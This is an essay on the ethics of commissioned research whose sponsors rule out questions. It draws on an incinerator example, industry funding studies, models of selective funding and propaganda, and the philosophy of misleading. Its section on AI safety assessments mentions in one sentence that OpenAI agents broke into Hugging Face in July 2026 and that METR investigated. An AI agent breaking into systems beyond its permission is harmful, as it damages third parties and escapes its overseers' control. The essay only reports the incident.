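# Whether Researchers Should Accept Commissions That Rule Out Certain Questions

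## What is a commission that rules questions out?

Commissioned research is research done at someone else's request, on terms both sides agree to. Ministries commission reviews of their policies, drug companies commission clinical trials, and city councils commission engineering studies before they build. Commissioners usually pay for the work and choose its subject, and some also rule out certain questions. A ministry may want advice on how to run a programme, for example, but forbid the researcher from asking whether the programme should exist. A researcher who receives such an offer has to accept it, refuse it or negotiate the terms, and people in research ethics, programme evaluation and auditing disagree about which of these is right. Outside experts who test AI systems for companies and governments now face the same problem.

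*Commissioned research*, an article in the online library of the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, defines commissioned research by four features. External clients supply most of the money. The client chooses the theme and the research problems, but not the approach or the methods. The client, or other users it names, should benefit from the findings. The client also keeps some rights to use the results afterwards. Under this definition, choosing the questions is part of what makes research commissioned, so a client does nothing improper by choosing them, and an objection to a particular commission has to rest on something more.

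A **commission** is research that someone does at a sponsor's request on agreed terms, paid or unpaid. Unpaid work counts because a company that gives a researcher free access to its files, on condition that she avoids some of them, may have as much control over the result as one that pays her. The **sponsor** is the company, government or other body that requests the work or controls access to what the researcher studies. The **scope** consists of the questions, period, evidence and kinds of conclusion that the terms allow. An **exclusion** is a relevant question, period, body of evidence or kind of conclusion that the terms rule out. A **fixed premise** is a claim that the researcher must assume and may not test, such as that a project will go ahead.

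In an invented example, a city hires an engineer to compare two sites for a waste incinerator. The riverside site is cheaper to build on but lies upwind of a housing estate, while the site by the railway yard costs more and has no homes nearby. The city forbids her to ask whether it needs an incinerator or whether anyone will maintain the filters that clean the smoke. The need for an incinerator is a fixed premise. The upkeep of the filters is an excluded topic, but excluding it adds a further premise, because she cannot estimate the pollution at either site without assuming something about the filters, and the natural assumption is that they work.

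### When an exclusion matters

Every study leaves things out. The researcher may lack time or expertise. Privacy law may keep her from patients' records, a court may seal a file, or a security service may withhold the plans of a power station. Karen Kirkhart, one of two evaluators commenting on an invented case in *The Entry/Contracting Stage* (Kirkhart and Chavis, 2008), concedes that "no single evaluation tackles all potentially relevant questions". If narrowness alone made a commission unacceptable, researchers would have to refuse every commission.

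An exclusion matters when the answer to the omitted question could change what the intended reader should conclude or do. The engineer's contract may also leave out the colour of the chimney without affecting the council's decision. Leaving out the filters matters because the riverside site probably wins on cost if they work, but if the city neglects them, smoke drifts over the estate and the railway yard may be the better choice. Leaving out the question of need matters too. The answer wouldn't change how the two sites rank, but a council that learned it had no use for an incinerator should build on neither.

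This test does not depend on the sponsor's motive. A limit that protects patients' privacy can leave as large a gap in the reader's knowledge as one that protects a minister from embarrassment. Motive matters to whether anyone deserves blame, and it probably affects how readily the sponsor will let the researcher mention the gap.

The test is harder to apply than to state. In the case that Kirkhart and Chavis discuss, a state child protection agency has run a project for nearly two and a half years to improve coordination among the bodies that serve neglected and abused children. Its associate director wants an evaluator to find out from staff whether working relationships have improved. She won't let the evaluator question children, parents or foster families, because she thinks they would only vent. David Chavis thinks a sound study of relations between agencies is possible on those terms.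 In his view, hearing from the families would make the study more thorough, but the client did not ask for that, and an evaluator who insists on it may be pressing a personal value rather than a requirement of method. Kirkhart thinks nobody can tell whether case management has improved by asking only the people who manage the cases.

This dispute is partly about what the study claims to answer. Staff can say whether the agencies now share information, but they cannot reliably say whether a foster family is better off. Kirkhart would still object if the study dropped every claim about better case management. She argues that the agency exists to protect these children, and that an evaluation that cannot detect harm to them fails the public. She has a point, because whoever decides whether to continue or extend the project will want to read the evaluation and needs to know whether the project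 hurts children, whatever question the associate director had in mind.

### Four kinds of exclusion

Sponsors can exclude a *topic*. In 2012 the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, John Beddington, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the technical risks of hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which operators pump fluid into shale rock at high pressure to release gas. *Shale gas extraction in the UK* (2012) concluded that operators and regulators could manage the health, safety and environmental risks effectively, provided that they adopted and enforced best practice. It did not analyse the risks to the climate or those of burning the gas, and it left the decision on whether extraction should go ahead to the government. The summary states all of this. It is less clear who excluded climate, because the two questions in the terms of reference ask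 about "environmental risks" without mentioning climate.

The omission mattered to readers. In *We need proper research into the climate impacts of shale gas*, Webster (2012) collected that day's headlines, including "Fracking should go ahead in Britain, report says". She also quoted James Wilsdon, a former director of the Royal Society's Science Policy Centre, who said the academies had answered some useful questions but thought bodies with such authority should acknowledge the full set of issues.

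A sponsor can also fix a *premise*, so that the researcher may study how to do something but not whether to do it. The UK Government's *Review of Post-18 Education and Funding Terms of Reference* (2018) set up an independent panel, chaired by Philip Augar, to contribute to a review of universities and technical education on which ministers would make the final decisions. The panel could consider the level, terms and duration of students' payments, but not whether students should contribute to the cost of their studies or whether to cap student numbers.

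The same document bars a *kind of conclusion*. The review was to make no recommendations on taxation or on the terms of loans that students had taken out before 2012. A ban of this sort lets researchers investigate freely but stops them from stating certain conclusions. Here it also reinforced the fixed premise, because a panel member who came to believe that taxpayers should bear the whole cost could neither question the students' share nor propose the tax to replace it.

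Finally, a sponsor can rule out a *period or body of evidence*. The associate director did so when she kept the families' testimony out of the evaluation. The city would do so if it told its engineer to use wind records only from the summer, when the wind blows away from the estate.

These differences have some practical importance because the Norwegian committees permit some of these exclusions and not others. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Guidelines for Research Ethics in the Social Sciences and the Humanities* allow sponsors to guide the choice of topic and influence the research questions, but not to determine the selection of data, the methods, the conclusions or the presentation of results. A sponsor in Norway therefore cannot order researchers to ignore the winter wind, but might be allowed to order them to leave filters aside. A ban on recommendations is harder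 to classify, because a sponsor who wants no advice on tax has not dictated the findings.

This line is not very secure, because a sponsor who may not forbid a body of evidence can often get the same result by rewriting the question. If the associate director asks only how staff feel about one another, the study will leave out the families' testimony even though no one has forbidden it.

### Limits on questions and suppression of findings

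Limiting the questions a researcher may investigate is different from suppressing what she finds. The International Program for Development Evaluation Training's *Evaluation Ethics, Politics, Standards, and Guiding Principles* (2007) lists them separately among ethical problems adapted from a survey of American evaluators by Morris and Cohn. In one entry, a stakeholder declares relevant questions "off-limits". In another, a stakeholder deliberately modifies the findings before release.

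Suppressing results can look like excluding a period from a study. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, describes a trial of the painkiller celecoxib in which the investigators reported fewer stomach and intestinal ulcers than with other painkillers after six months of treatment. When they published, they already had the data for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage. If the terms of a commission had ended the trial at six months, readers would have known just as little about the second half of the year, but nobody would have been hiding anything from them.

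Pressure to change wording also counts as suppression. In a discussion case from the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, also titled *Commissioned research*, a commissioner presses a researcher to soften her criticism and insists that only the form would change. Her manager, afraid of losing an important client, overrules her.

The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees treat suppression much more severely than limits on questions. Sponsors may influence what a researcher asks, but they may not withhold results they dislike. This distinction makes sense as a judgement of conduct, since a person who suppresses a finding knows what it is. It serves the public less well, because a suppressed finding can sometimes be recovered. If the engineer finds that the city has no budget for filters and an official deletes the page, a colleague may have kept a copy. But if her contract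 prevents her from looking, she has no finding to record. Some terms fall between the two. A redaction right, for example, lets the sponsor remove information from a report before publication. Both sides agree to it at the start, but the sponsor uses it once the findings are in.

### What the parties want, and what the researcher can do

Sponsors have respectable reasons for narrowing a study. They need an answer in time for a decision and within a budget. An elected government may have already decided to do something and want advice only on how. Chavis goes further, saying that clients have every right, and often a duty to their own organisation, to reduce the scope as they see fit within ethical and technical limits. Sponsors also have less respectable reasons, and a researcher reading a draft contract usually cannot tell which kind is behind a restriction.

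The researcher wants income, access to material and the next contract, but she also wants to protect her reputation and her freedom to follow the evidence. These interests conflict more often than researchers like to admit. *Contract Research* (2003), by the National Committees for Research Ethics in Norway, drew on focus groups and a survey of researchers. In a later article, the committees describe its main finding as reassuring: commissioned research does not usually compromise accepted standards of quality. Yet Knut Ruyter, who worked on the study, told the research news site Science Norway that the team was surprised by how willing scientists were to compromise results to win a contract.

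The public is not a party to the contract, but it lives with the decision that follows and has an interest in reliable knowledge about it. People disagree about how far that interest should bind the sponsor. The economist Per Schreiner, who criticised a draft of *Contract Research*, held that clients must be able to buy knowledge for internal use so that they can prepare for objections. The National Committees for Research Ethics in Norway answered that a client may buy consultancy on those terms, but not research.

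A researcher offered a restricted commission can respond in three ways. **Refusal** means turning the work down. **Qualified participation** means accepting it on stated conditions, such as the right to publish and to name the exclusions. **Acceptance as offered** means working within the sponsor's terms without adding conditions. The engineer could decline, though the city may then hire someone else. She could agree to compare the sites on the condition that her report opens by stating that the city ruled out two questions and that her ranking holds only if the filters work. Or she could deliver the comparison without telling the council what it leaves out.

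Kirkhart and Chavis differ in this way. Kirkhart would negotiate at length and, if the families were still excluded, would probably not pursue the contract. Chavis would accept, build trust with the associate director, and raise the families' experience when he went through the findings with her. He might also leave money in the budget for a follow-up study. Other professions leave less to individual judgment. Auditors, for example, have a written rule for engagements whose scope the client limits.

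Researchers can sometimes renegotiate even a premise that the commission had fixed. The Norwegian parliament had framed the inquiry behind *Contract Research* around the freedom, openness and independence of research. The team objected that these words carried assumptions, for example that university research already meets the standard, and instead asked whether the public has grounds for confidence in research that an interested party funds. Other researchers have less room to negotiate. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees point out that in a competitive tender the text is fixed, bidders may ask only for clarification, and the winner has very little scope to renegotiate. Such bidders may have to either accept the commission as offered or refuse it.

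### AI safety assessments

An AI safety assessment is a study of whether an AI system could cause serious harm and whether the measures against that harm work. Assessors test what a model can do, for instance whether it can help someone break into a computer network. They also watch how it behaves when they give it tools and a long task, and they try to get round its safeguards. AI companies do much of this themselves, but they also invite third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that assess a company's models, safeguards or incidents. One of these is METR, a non-profit that investigated the conduct of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models.

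Outsiders can try a product that is on sale, but the company normally holds any unreleased model, any version with its safeguards switched off and the internal records of an incident. An evaluator sees these only if the company agrees, whereas the engineer could walk to both sites and measure the wind herself. The company is therefore the sponsor even when it pays nothing, and it sets the scope through the access it grants. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees say that private companies should open their activities and data to research even when its purposes do not suit them, but accept that a company may have legitimate reasons, such as competitive advantage, to limit access.

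## Does the sponsor's choice of questions change what becomes known?

A sponsor that leaves a question out of one study does little damage if someone else is studying it. The damage is greater when everyone who pays for research in a field has a reason to avoid the same question. **Agenda bias** is the distortion of a body of knowledge by the choice of questions, which can occur even when each study is sound.

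Suppose twenty cities hire engineers to compare incinerator sites and tell them to assume working filters. Each engineer does the work correctly and reports that pollution at the cheaper site would stay within safe limits. No city pays anyone to find out how often councils neglect their filters, because a bad answer might stop construction. A few years later, a ministry commissions a literature review. The reviewer finds twenty competent studies, all reporting low pollution, and unless she notices their shared assumption, she will conclude that incinerators near housing are safe. Combining twenty studies tends to cancel out individual engineers' mistakes but not an assumption they all share, so a twenty-first study on the same terms would only make her more confident. Peer review is little help, because referees mostly check whether a study answers its own question.

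Sound research on one question can also mislead people about another. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) retells a case documented by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The American tobacco industry's research council supported Wilhelm Hueper, a National Cancer Institute researcher who used sound methods to show convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry valued his work because evidence of other causes made it easier to obscure the role of cigarettes. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives this technique its name and describes how companies fund and share research that is accurate and often of high quality, but misleading on something important.

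### Studies of industry funding

Fabbri and colleagues (2018) gathered the evidence on industry sponsorship and research agendas in a scoping review, which maps existing research without estimating the size of an effect. They searched three databases for articles up to September 2017, checked reference lists and wrote to experts. They accepted empirical studies and systematic reviews of any design from any field. They excluded editorials, articles that dealt only with industry's influence on later stages such as methods and results, and articles that did not separate industry money from other funding. This left 36 articles.

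Nineteen of these compared research topics by funder at a single point in time and showed that industry favours work on marketable products, processes or activities. Seven drew on companies' internal documents, which revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields by promoting topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

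Lyons (2018), in *Anything to declare?*, told Australian general practitioners that, on this evidence, corporate interests can skew research outcomes in ways that conflict with public health. The study designs support a weaker claim. A comparison at one point in time can show that companies fund different topics from other funders, but not that their money changed what anyone studied. The companies may have picked people who already worked on those topics, and other funders may have paid for research on the rest. Internal documents are much better evidence of what a company intended, but they come from companies whose papers became public, in the tobacco industry's case through lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how common such strategies are.

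The interviews have a different weakness. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own agendas. It also reports that earlier studies disagree on whether commercial ties have skewed university research. Studies that look only for direct ties could also understate companies' influence, because they may miss indirect effects on researchers who never took their money. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* collects complaints from alcohol researchers, one of whom says the industry neglects many key policy questions, but the paper warns that these are views, not empirical findings.

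*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites another study by Fabbri and colleagues, which found that 40% of the food industry's projects looked at physical inactivity as a cause of ill health, while 10% looked at highly processed foods. This raises the question of why food companies would study inactivity four times as often, although the percentages alone don't show that other funders chose differently.

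### Coca-Cola and energy balance

Coca-Cola's internal documents partly answer this question for one company. Coca-Cola proposed and supported the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who studied obesity in terms of the balance between energy consumed and energy burned. The proposal described a collaborative effort to reduce obesity. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* analyses the proposal and the company's emails, and concludes that Coca-Cola wanted the network as a "weapon" to "change the conversation" about obesity. The company also wanted the public to see the network as an "honest broker". One of the network's leading members said there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that fast food and sugary drinks contribute to obesity, despite a great deal of evidence that they do.

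Coca-Cola also funded research on the same theme. *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?* used the lists of funded experts that the company released for six countries in late 2015 and early 2016. The scientist who had published the most articles with Coca-Cola's funding had received about $5.4 million to study energy balance at high levels of energy intake. He was also pivotal in creating the network.

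*How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* examines five email exchanges from 2012 to 2014. In one, Rhona Applebaum of Coca-Cola circulated a memo to researchers the company sponsored, saying that it had no role in the speakers' "choice of topics". Yet the exchanges show that she took part in discussions about which topics to choose. According to *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers*, a $100,000 donation gave the company opportunities to shape the 2012 programme. Applebaum wrote that the sponsorship had allowed the company two panels, "which we had no part in designing other than suggesting a topic area". The panels dealt with sedentary behaviour and the future of physical activity policy and research.

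She seems to have meant this as reassurance, but the topic was what Coca-Cola had reason to control. Speakers on sedentary behaviour can say whatever they like about it without hurting a company that sells sugary drinks. Exercise is still good for people, and none of this evidence shows a scientist inventing data. The documents are also much better evidence of what Coca-Cola wanted than of what it got. They do not show how many doctors or officials came to worry less about soft drinks, or what the same scientists would have studied with other funding.

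### Industrial selection

A sponsor may not need to influence the researchers it funds if it can choose which ones to fund. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue this from the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias). Arrhythmias precede most heart attacks, so it seemed likely that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which could be established in days or weeks, while measuring survival took years. Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. After Winkle identified possible deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with industry, and he became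 more prominent. When the manufacturers convened a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate these medicines, they arranged for him to chair it.

In 1989 the investigators in a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had caused tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths. The companies had in effect excluded evidence about the death rate by hiring people who were not collecting it, without writing any such restriction into a contract.

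Holman and Bruner then built a computer model in which no researcher can be corrupted. Twenty simulated researchers decide whether to give patients a drug or withhold it. Withholding is better, since 50% of patients recover without the drug and 45% with it. But each researcher measures recovery in her own way, and some of these methods make the drug look more effective than it is. The researchers share their data, revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and choose whichever option they think is better. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be copied. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method inflates the drug's success rate beyond a set threshold.

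Suppose, using invented numbers in the model's range, that each of the twenty researchers runs 75 trials a round and that five use methods that favor the drug. One of the other fifteen retires and a newcomer takes the open place. Without the company's funding, the newcomer has 5 chances in 19 of copying a method that favors the drug, or 26%. If the company pays for 100 more trials by each of the five, they run 875 of the 1,925 trials, and the newcomer's chance of copying one of them rises to 45%. A newcomer who does so also qualifies for funding, which makes the next newcomer even more likely to copy a favorable method.

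In the simulations, even modest company funding made the community less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and more funding had a larger effect. When every researcher used the same method, the company had nothing to select between, so its funding had no effect. Adding a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made the problem worse, because the company's money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive. A public funder that ignored industry-funded trials did much better.

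Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the model assumes the company knows too much, since no company knows in advance which results a scientist's method will yield. In their own model, the company has to learn this from experience and still moves the scientific consensus. Allocating some of the funding at random counteracts the effect. They also doubt that a public funder could discount industry-funded work in practice, because scientists disclose such funding inconsistently.

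Both models show that selection can distort a field, but neither shows how often it does. Some evidence is consistent with them. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite analyses of many clinical trials in which industry's trials favoured the sponsor more often than independent ones did, although their methods were at least as good by the usual checks. But other choices, such as what to compare a drug with, could produce the same pattern. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind can't show whether a competitor's drug works better. In the heart drug case, cost may have mattered as much as commercial interest. Counting irregular heartbeats is far cheaper than counting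 deaths, so a funder with no stake in the answer might have preferred it too.

### Selective sharing

Weatherall and colleagues examine what happens to results after studies are done. In their model, a group of scientists tests a new treatment against an old one that works half the time. The new treatment is better, but by chance some studies' results favor the old one. Policy makers do no research. Each hears from a few scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only genuine studies with results against the new treatment. The policy makers then update their beliefs correctly on everything they hear.

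Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients. An official knows only that the rate is either 60% or 40%, and at first she gives the higher rate a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. Ten teams treat ten patients each and cure 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4 of them.

A cure is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is good as if it is bad, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is bad as if it is good. The official therefore multiplies her odds that the treatment is good by 1.5 for each cure beyond the number of failures, and divides them by 1.5 for each failure beyond the number of cures. A team that cured six patients and failed with four has two more cures than failures, so its results multiply her odds by 2.25. The propagandist sends her the results of the two teams that cured only four patients each. Together, those teams had four more failures than cures, so their results divide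 her odds by about 5.

| Teams she hears from directly (six cures each) | Her belief that the treatment is better, without the propagandist | With the propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 13% |
| Two | 63% | 25% |
| Three | 79% | 43% |

Someone who saw all ten studies would be more than 99.9% sure that the treatment was better. The official who hears from one team and the propagandist becomes more sceptical. If she hears from two teams as well as the propagandist, her view doesn't change, and with three she slowly becomes more confident that the treatment is better. If every round of research went like this one, the official with one team would be less than 1% sure of this after five rounds, long after the scientists had agreed that the treatment was better.

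The full simulations follow the same pattern. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when each study was large, since large studies rarely favor the worse treatment. Adding scientists often made policy makers do worse if they kept listening to the same number, because more studies gave the propagandist more misleading results to share. Weatherall and colleagues also tried a propagandist who runs its own experiments and publishes only the favorable results. It did best by splitting its budget into the smallest possible studies. But selectively sharing other people's work was often more effective and cost less.

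The policy makers in this model never wonder why the same source keeps sending them bad news about the treatment. A reader who did could discount it. The model also leaves out the hardest case, a question that nobody has studied. The reader then has no stray results to learn from and no larger literature to check against, so she relies on what she already believed or takes the lack of research to mean that there is no problem.

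### Harmful narrowing and specialisation

Sponsors also pay for much research that might not otherwise be done. Bero (2019) reports that by 2011 industry supplied two-thirds of the world's medical research funding. She regards this as a threat to academic freedom, and describes a young academic whose supervisor had signed a contract that barred her from publishing her results. But nobody has shown that governments would replace the money if companies withdrew it. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who write systematic reviews, cautions about industry's influence but acknowledges that industry funds work on legitimate and useful questions. Even the tobacco money that went to Hueper helped establish a true finding about asbestos that mattered to people who worked with it.

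Public funders have agendas too. Ministers fixed the premises of the British review of student finance before its panel began. *How governments influence public health research*, a summary from ESWI, a European group of influenza scientists, warns that government involvement can pull research away from academic practice and endanger its integrity. In the heart drug case, many of the researchers paid by industry also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Replacing a company with a ministry changes which questions are unwelcome but may not reduce their number.

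Narrowing the research question can also help. The trial that exposed the problem with the heart drugs succeeded because it tested only whether patients who took them lived longer, and didn't try to test the theory of arrhythmia. Weatherall and colleagues would rather funders paid for a few powerful studies than many weak ones, which means each funder would cover fewer questions.

A sponsor may favour certain topics because it knows them best or because it wants to avoid research that could reveal a danger. The share of its budget that goes to each topic can't by itself show which. Most of the cross-sectional studies in the review by Fabbri and colleagues found companies funding research close to what they can sell, which they would also do if they were harmlessly specialising. Coca-Cola's funding of exercise research is more suspicious, because a drinks company that stuck to what it knew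 would study drinks.

If universities or public bodies are already studying the neglected question properly, the sponsor has only divided the labour. If nobody is, and the answer could change a decision, the sponsor's narrowing does harm whatever its motive. The most telling evidence is probably how a sponsor responds when a researcher's results become unwelcome but her subject stays the same. A sponsor that simply specialised in that subject would keep paying her, whereas the drug companies dropped Winkle. Researchers could also compare a field before and after a major sponsor arrives, or compare scientists who won its grants with similar scientists who narrowly missed them. If the winners abandoned awkward questions and the others did not, the money would be the likely cause. Internal records of rejected proposals would be better still, though outsiders rarely see them.

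### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Such records would help with a recent dispute at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist on its research team, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) relays reporting by the magazine WIRED, whose sources said he had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. They said he described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left. People who spoke to WIRED anonymously said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred favourable findings, for example that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

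OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that he did not want to avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI is a research institution that also puts AI into the world, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". The quoted passage does not make clear whether he was calling for OpenAI to fix problems as well as describe them or giving a reason to publish fewer unwelcome results.

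Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, complained before Cunningham did. When he left in October 2024, he said he had found it increasingly hard to publish on every subject he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team he then led and moving its economic researchers under Chatterji. The reorganisation is consistent with either side's account.

The allegation that OpenAI held back unwelcome economic findings rests largely on anonymous sources, and eWeek names no study that the company blocked. It also concerns employees, whose work an employer can direct far more closely than a sponsor normally directs an outside researcher's. If true, it describes limits on publication more than limits on questions, though economists who expect the company to shelve a paper on job losses may stop proposing such papers. OpenAI could answer much of the allegation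 by publishing a list of the economic projects its staff proposed, started and finished, with the reasons why some were never published.

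## When does a correct answer to a narrow question mislead?

Agenda bias builds up over many studies, but a single sound study can also leave its reader with a false belief. Suppose the engineer who compares the two incinerator sites writes, "The riverside is the better site for the incinerator. It costs less, and the yearly chance of a dangerous release is 0.1%." Her figure is right if the filters work, and the city told her to assume they will. A councillor who reads this will probably conclude that the city needs an incinerator and that the riverside is a safe place for it, though the engineer has stated neither. Philosophers of language call the first a presupposition and the second an implicature, and the engineer has to deal with them differently.

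### What a question takes for granted

A **presupposition** is something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "China has stopped stockpiling metals", which takes for granted that China used to stockpile them. The assumption remains even if someone denies the sentence or turns it into a question.

According to *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a question presupposes whatever every direct answer to it presupposes. For example, anyone who explains why Rex started the fire accepts that he started it. The city asks which site is better for the incinerator, and both direct answers presuppose that there will be one. An engineer who thinks the city doesn't need an incinerator would have to reject the question to say so, but her contract forbids that.

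Listeners often come to believe a presupposition they did not already share, a process linguists call accommodation. A councillor may therefore come away from a report believing that the city needs an incinerator, even though the report offers no evidence for it. Sponsors can exploit this. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues found that ordinary speakers count a question as a lie when it presupposes something the speaker believes to be false and means to convey. By that standard, an official who knows there is no money for upkeep may be lying by asking how far the working filters will cut pollution at each site.

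The engineer can avoid endorsing the assumption by putting it in an "if" clause. "The knave stole the tarts" presupposes that there is a knave, but "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" does not. She can likewise write "If the city builds an incinerator and maintains its filters, the riverside is the better site" without claiming that the city will do either.

### What a reader infers from silence

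An **implicature** is something a speaker conveys without saying it. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explains it by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate. Each expects the other to give as much information as the conversation requires, to have evidence for it, to be relevant and to be clear. Listeners use these expectations to fill in what the speaker leaves out. In one example, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that it is open, or at least may be.

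The councillor reads the engineer's report in the same way. The city hired the engineer to help it choose a site, and recommending the riverside would not help if she thought it would poison the estate. The councillor assumes she would have mentioned such a danger, and concludes from her silence that she thinks the site is acceptable. But she has said only that the riverside is better than the railway yard, which could be true even if both sites were terrible.

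Readers can sometimes infer what a writer has left out. Grice imagines a teacher whose reference for a philosophy student praises only his English and his attendance. The reader knows that the teacher could say more, and infers that the student is no good at philosophy. The councillor cannot make such an inference, because she doesn't know that the contract ruled out the filters.

Grice distinguishes quietly breaking a conversational rule, which is liable to mislead, from openly opting out of it, as when someone says that his lips are sealed. An engineer breaks the rule if she doesn't mention that the city did not let her examine the upkeep of the filters. If she reports this restriction, she opts out, and nobody should take her silence about upkeep as reassurance. She can also cancel the implicature by adding that she has not found either site to be safe.

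The city might object that these expectations depend on the purpose of the commission, which was only to rank two sites, just as a tailor who doesn't mention a customer's heart implies nothing about his health. That objection is reasonable for the officials who wrote the contract, but weak for councillors and residents who never saw it and naturally assume that the city wanted to find somewhere safe.

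### The incinerator's risk with and without the condition

How badly the report misleads depends on the numbers. Suppose the yearly chance of a dangerous release is 0.1% if the city maintains the filters and 20% if it does not, and that maintenance lapses in 10% of years. The contract allows the engineer to report only the 0.1%. The chance that matters to people on the estate covers both kinds of year:

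0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.09% + 2% = 2.09%

This is about 21 times the permitted figure. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one release in thirty years is about 47%, not 3%. The years the engineer had to ignore account for about 96% of the risk.

The full figure can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a release at the riverside would do $50 million of damage, a release at the railway yard would do almost none, and the railway yard costs $10 million more to build on. With the permitted figure, the expected damage at the riverside over thirty years is $1.5 million, so the riverside is cheaper. With the full figure, the expected damage is about $31 million, so the railway yard is cheaper by about $21 million.

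The engineer wouldn't need to know precisely how often a real city's maintenance will lapse, because with these numbers a lapse in one year out of 200 is enough to double the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials, but risk managers often have to rely on rough, contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement, because nothing better is available when a choice is unavoidable.

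Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same sum to a more general problem. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives that chance only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. P(X | A) is the chance of X if A is true, and ¬A means that A is false. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

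Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. The full risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, and concludes that most of the upper limit on its risk comes from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

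Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw in the analysis is more likely to mean the risk is higher than reported than lower. Correcting for possible flaws hardly matters when the reported risk is 10%. An exclusion is therefore most dangerous in a report that declares something very safe. Unlike the scientists Ord and colleagues have in mind, who cannot know where their mistakes are, the engineer knows exactly which assumption the city fixed, so she has less excuse.

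### Is misleading better than lying?

The engineer could say that everything she wrote was true, given her instructions. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, rejects the common view that misleading someone with a truth is less bad than lying. She argues that, other things equal, deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them. As Barber (2019) reconstructs her argument in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, if the distinction matters, lying and misleading must differ in outcome, motive or method. But a liar and a misleader can have the same motive and produce the same false belief, and the difference in method is morally trivial, like the choice between a gun and a dagger. Saul allows that lying under oath may be worse than misleading under oath. She also thinks that people who wrongly believe lying is worse may reveal a bad character if they lie anyway.

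Barber accepts the conclusion about lying but thinks Saul is too quick to dismiss method in general. Asking a neighbour for his bicycle is different from taking it in the night, even if the motive and outcome are the same. Sam Berstler defends the distinction between lying and misleading, arguing that liars treat other speakers of their language unfairly and misleaders do not. Viebahn replies that some lies don't involve this unfairness. *Better Lie* reverses the usual ranking and argues that misleading is generally worse, because it exploits both the listener's trust in what the speaker says and her willingness to work out what he means.

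Another defence of misleading is that the listener draws the false inference herself and so shares responsibility for it. *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, a review of Saul's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports her reply that a mugger is no less guilty if his victim walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. The reviewer doubts the comparison, since a misled person has to form a belief and a mugging victim needn't do anything. That difference matters little here, because the councillor could have resisted the inference only by knowing about a restriction that the report concealed.

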